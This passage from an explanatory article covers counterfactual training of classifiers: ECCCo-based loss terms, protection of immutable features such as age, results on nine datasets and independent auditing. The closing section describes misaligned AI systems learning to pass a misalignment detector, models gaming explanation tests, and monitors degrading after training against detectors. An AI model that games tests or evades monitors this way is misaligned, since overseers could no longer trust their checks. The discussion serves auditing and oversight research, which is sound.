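The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, the contrastive term, uses the same energy as ECCCo. This energy is low for inputs the model associates with a class. Suppose the energy for "approve" is −2 for a real approved applicant and −5 for the counterfactual at (6, 1). The term is then −2 − (−5) = 3. Training reduces the term by lowering the energy of the real applicant and raising that of the counterfactual, so the next search is less likely to end at (6, 1). As the counterfactuals become more like real applicants,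 the two effects increasingly cancel out.

The third term reuses the unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples. They have barely changed, so they should keep their original label, and the term trains the model to assign it. This adds almost no computation because the search has already produced them. The last term keeps the energies from growing without limit. In the paper's tests on artificial data, giving this term too little weight often made the counterfactuals less plausible than those of an ordinary model.

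Real data are a poor standard for judging whether a counterfactual is plausible if the data contain the fault. If the lender's past approvals include nobody from the refused postcode, a plausible counterfactual for someone who lives there must change her address. Counterfactual training could then strengthen the postcode rule while making the explanations look more realistic.

### Features people cannot change

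The method lets the lender protect chosen features, though its purpose is to give people advice they can follow. A 25-year-old can't become 45 to get a loan. If age is protected, the search keeps it fixed, and the contrastive term treats the real approved applicant as 25 too. If a feature can change in only one direction, the software makes this substitution only when matching the real example would require a change in the other direction.

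Altmeyer and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with softmax outputs, protecting a feature from the contrastive term makes the classifier less sensitive to that feature relative to the others. They assume that the features follow independent normal distributions within each class, that each feature has the same spread in every class, and that at least one unprotected feature helps to distinguish the classes.

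The proof looks at how the contrastive term changes the weight $\theta_{y^+,d}$ of feature $d$ in the score for the target class:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_{y^+,d}}\big[\mathcal{E}_\theta(x^+,y^+)-\mathcal{E}_\theta(x'_{\text{CE}},y^+)\big]=x'_d-x^+_d.$$

If approved applicants tend to be older, this difference is usually negative for age, and training increases the weight of age. Protecting age sets the difference to zero. The weights of the other features still grow, so age matters less by comparison.

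The result is only relative, because the ordinary classification loss still rewards the model for using age and protection doesn't remove that influence. The independence assumption also treats age as having no stand-ins, though the length of someone's credit history, for example, rises with age. The paper acknowledges that such stand-ins can defeat the protection, and that an owner could misuse it to base decisions on features that disadvantaged people find harder to change.

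### Results on nine datasets

The researchers compared small neural networks trained this way with identical networks trained conventionally, using ECCCo to explain both. They measured implausibility by average distance, as in the ECCCo experiments, and by a second score that compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of real examples. The second score can detect the midway counterfactuals that an average distance misses. Cost is how far a counterfactual moves from the original input when some features are protected. The table shows percentage reductions, so a negative number means the result got worse. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

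| Dataset | Implausibility, distance | Implausibility, whole set | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (artificial) | 26.3 | 51.3 | 16.4 |
| Circles (artificial) | 58.9 | 93.8 | 43.0 |
| Moons (artificial) | 19.6 | 8.0* | 5.2 |
| Overlapping clusters (artificial) | −1.9* | −27.7* | 40.9 |
| Adult income | 0.2* | 34.4 | 4.0* |
| California Housing | 10.7 | 63.1 | 44.2 |
| Credit-card default | 10.1 | 50.4 | −18.2 |
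| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7 | 24.8 | 66.0 |
| MNIST digits | 6.4 | −70.3* | −35.1 |
| Average | 15.64 | 25.29 | 18.49 |

The averages combine very different results across datasets. The first implausibility score fell by about 26% on the artificial datasets but only about 8% on the real ones. The second average depends heavily on MNIST, where the standard error was more than 200 percentage points. Without MNIST, it would be 37%.

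The distance between inputs and their counterfactuals rose by 18% on the credit-default data and 35% on MNIST. The researchers suggest that realistic counterfactuals have to move further, and that small changes easily fooled the conventional MNIST network. Some of the reductions on other datasets may be misleading, because the distances cover only searches that reached the target class. On the overlapping clusters, the distance fell by 41%, but only 34% of searches succeeded after counterfactual training, compared with 56% before. The researchers say longer searches would succeed more often.

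The drop in performance is also a poor guide to whether protection worked. The researchers used Integrated Gradients to estimate how sensitive each network was to the protected features (age, in the four real tables).

| Dataset | Reduction in cost | Sensitivity to age, conventional training | Sensitivity to age, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 4%* | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| California Housing | 44% | 0.05 | 0.04 |
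| Credit-card default | −18% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 66% | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The two measures contradict each other on both credit datasets. On Give Me Some Credit, which had the largest fall in cost, measured sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. Integrated Gradients has weaknesses, and the paper says its settings may not have suited this dataset. A lender who had to show that age mattered less would still need to change applicants' ages and check how the decisions changed.

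The clearest benefit was robustness. When the researchers altered test inputs slightly to cause mistakes, the accuracy of some conventional networks fell almost to zero, while the counterfactually trained ones stayed much more accurate. Accuracy on unaltered data was mostly unaffected but fell substantially on the Give Me Some Credit dataset. The researchers suggest that the conventional network had relied on meaningless associations in that dataset. This is possible, but a lender would want proof before accepting a model that makes more wrong decisions.

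The researchers also trained networks with only the contrastive term or only the adversarial one. Each term improved robustness and, on most datasets, the plausibility of the counterfactuals. The full method produced the most robust networks, but on the two credit datasets its counterfactuals were no more plausible than those from the partial versions. ECCCo was the best generator to train with. REVISE sometimes reduced plausibility, as one would expect if the classifier learns little from another model's representation of the data. On the artificial datasets, the method also worked when the researchers used it only for the second half of training, which suggests that an owner might be able to repair an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

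### Can the same test still audit the model?

The researchers used ECCCo to generate the counterfactuals in training and in the main evaluation. They evaluated on new data and compared the counterfactuals with real examples, so improvement wasn't guaranteed. But a model can do better on this test without making better decisions. The function $g$ from the earlier example lowered the energy around the real applicants by 10 without changing any decision. Adding it here would cut the contrastive term from 3 to −7 and move ECCCo's counterfactuals towards real applicants. The penalty on large energies discourages this but doesn't prevent it.

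The contrastive term on its own made the networks more robust. The function $g$ can't affect accuracy, even on altered inputs, so the term must also have changed some of the networks' decisions. It is unknown how much of the gain in plausibility came from those changes.

The problem arises whenever developers train a model to pass the test that auditors will use. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example. Suppose 10% of the ways to train an AI system make it aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended. Suppose also that a test passes 90% of aligned systems and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 systems, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a system that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

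If developers discard the systems that fail and train new ones in other ways, a system that passes still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead reward each system for passing, and a misaligned system needs only a small change to pass, nearly all misaligned systems will pass. The chance that a passing system is aligned then falls back towards 10%.

This holds only if passing the test is easier to learn than alignment. Another post, *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals*, points out that training tends to produce whatever is easiest to learn, so a test can be useful in training if fixing the fault is easier than fooling the test. According to the post, tests that researchers keep updating during training probably do more damage to later audits than fixed ones. Counterfactual training generates new counterfactuals from the current model in every round, so it may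 carry this greater risk. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that developers should use some tests in training and hold others back. Similar concerns apply to language models trained to give faithful explanations, and Dingeto proposed decodability supervision partly because a model can learn to game a test of its explanations.

An independent check should not use the explanation method or the energy used in training. A different explanation method isn't always enough. Dembinsky and colleagues trained on plain gradients, and the improvement carried over to other gradient methods but only weakly to LIME, SHAP and deleting parts of the image, so an auditor who checked with Integrated Gradients, another gradient method, would have been too optimistic. In one case, the model's behaviour and its heat maps both improved, but the heat maps became less faithful, apparently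 because they had shifted further towards the clothes than the model had.

Their more direct check shows the model images that contain only the clothes or only the shortcut:

$$\Phi = \text{accuracy with only the clothes} - \text{accuracy with only the shortcut}.$$

A successful repair should raise $\Phi$, whatever the heat maps look like. *UNMASK* (2026) uses real data to test whether text classifiers rely on a suspicious cue. It looks at cases where the cue is present but the answer associated with it is wrong, and checks whether the model gives that answer more often than when the cue is absent.

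The lender's auditor could do the same with people from the refused postcode who have repaid their loans, comparing how often the retrained classifier refuses them with how often it refuses similar borrowers elsewhere. The auditor could also test the classifier by swapping postcodes on new applications. To look for other strange regions like the one at (6, 1), the auditor could use a counterfactual search that depends only on the classifier's probabilities, since $g$ can't affect those.

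Retraining a model can make a test stop working even if the test was not used in the training. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training a language model against one detector sometimes made a different detector less accurate. To check for this, the auditor can plant the postcode rule in a control model, give that model the same counterfactual training as the lender's classifier, confirm that the rule is still there, and then see whether the test still detects it.
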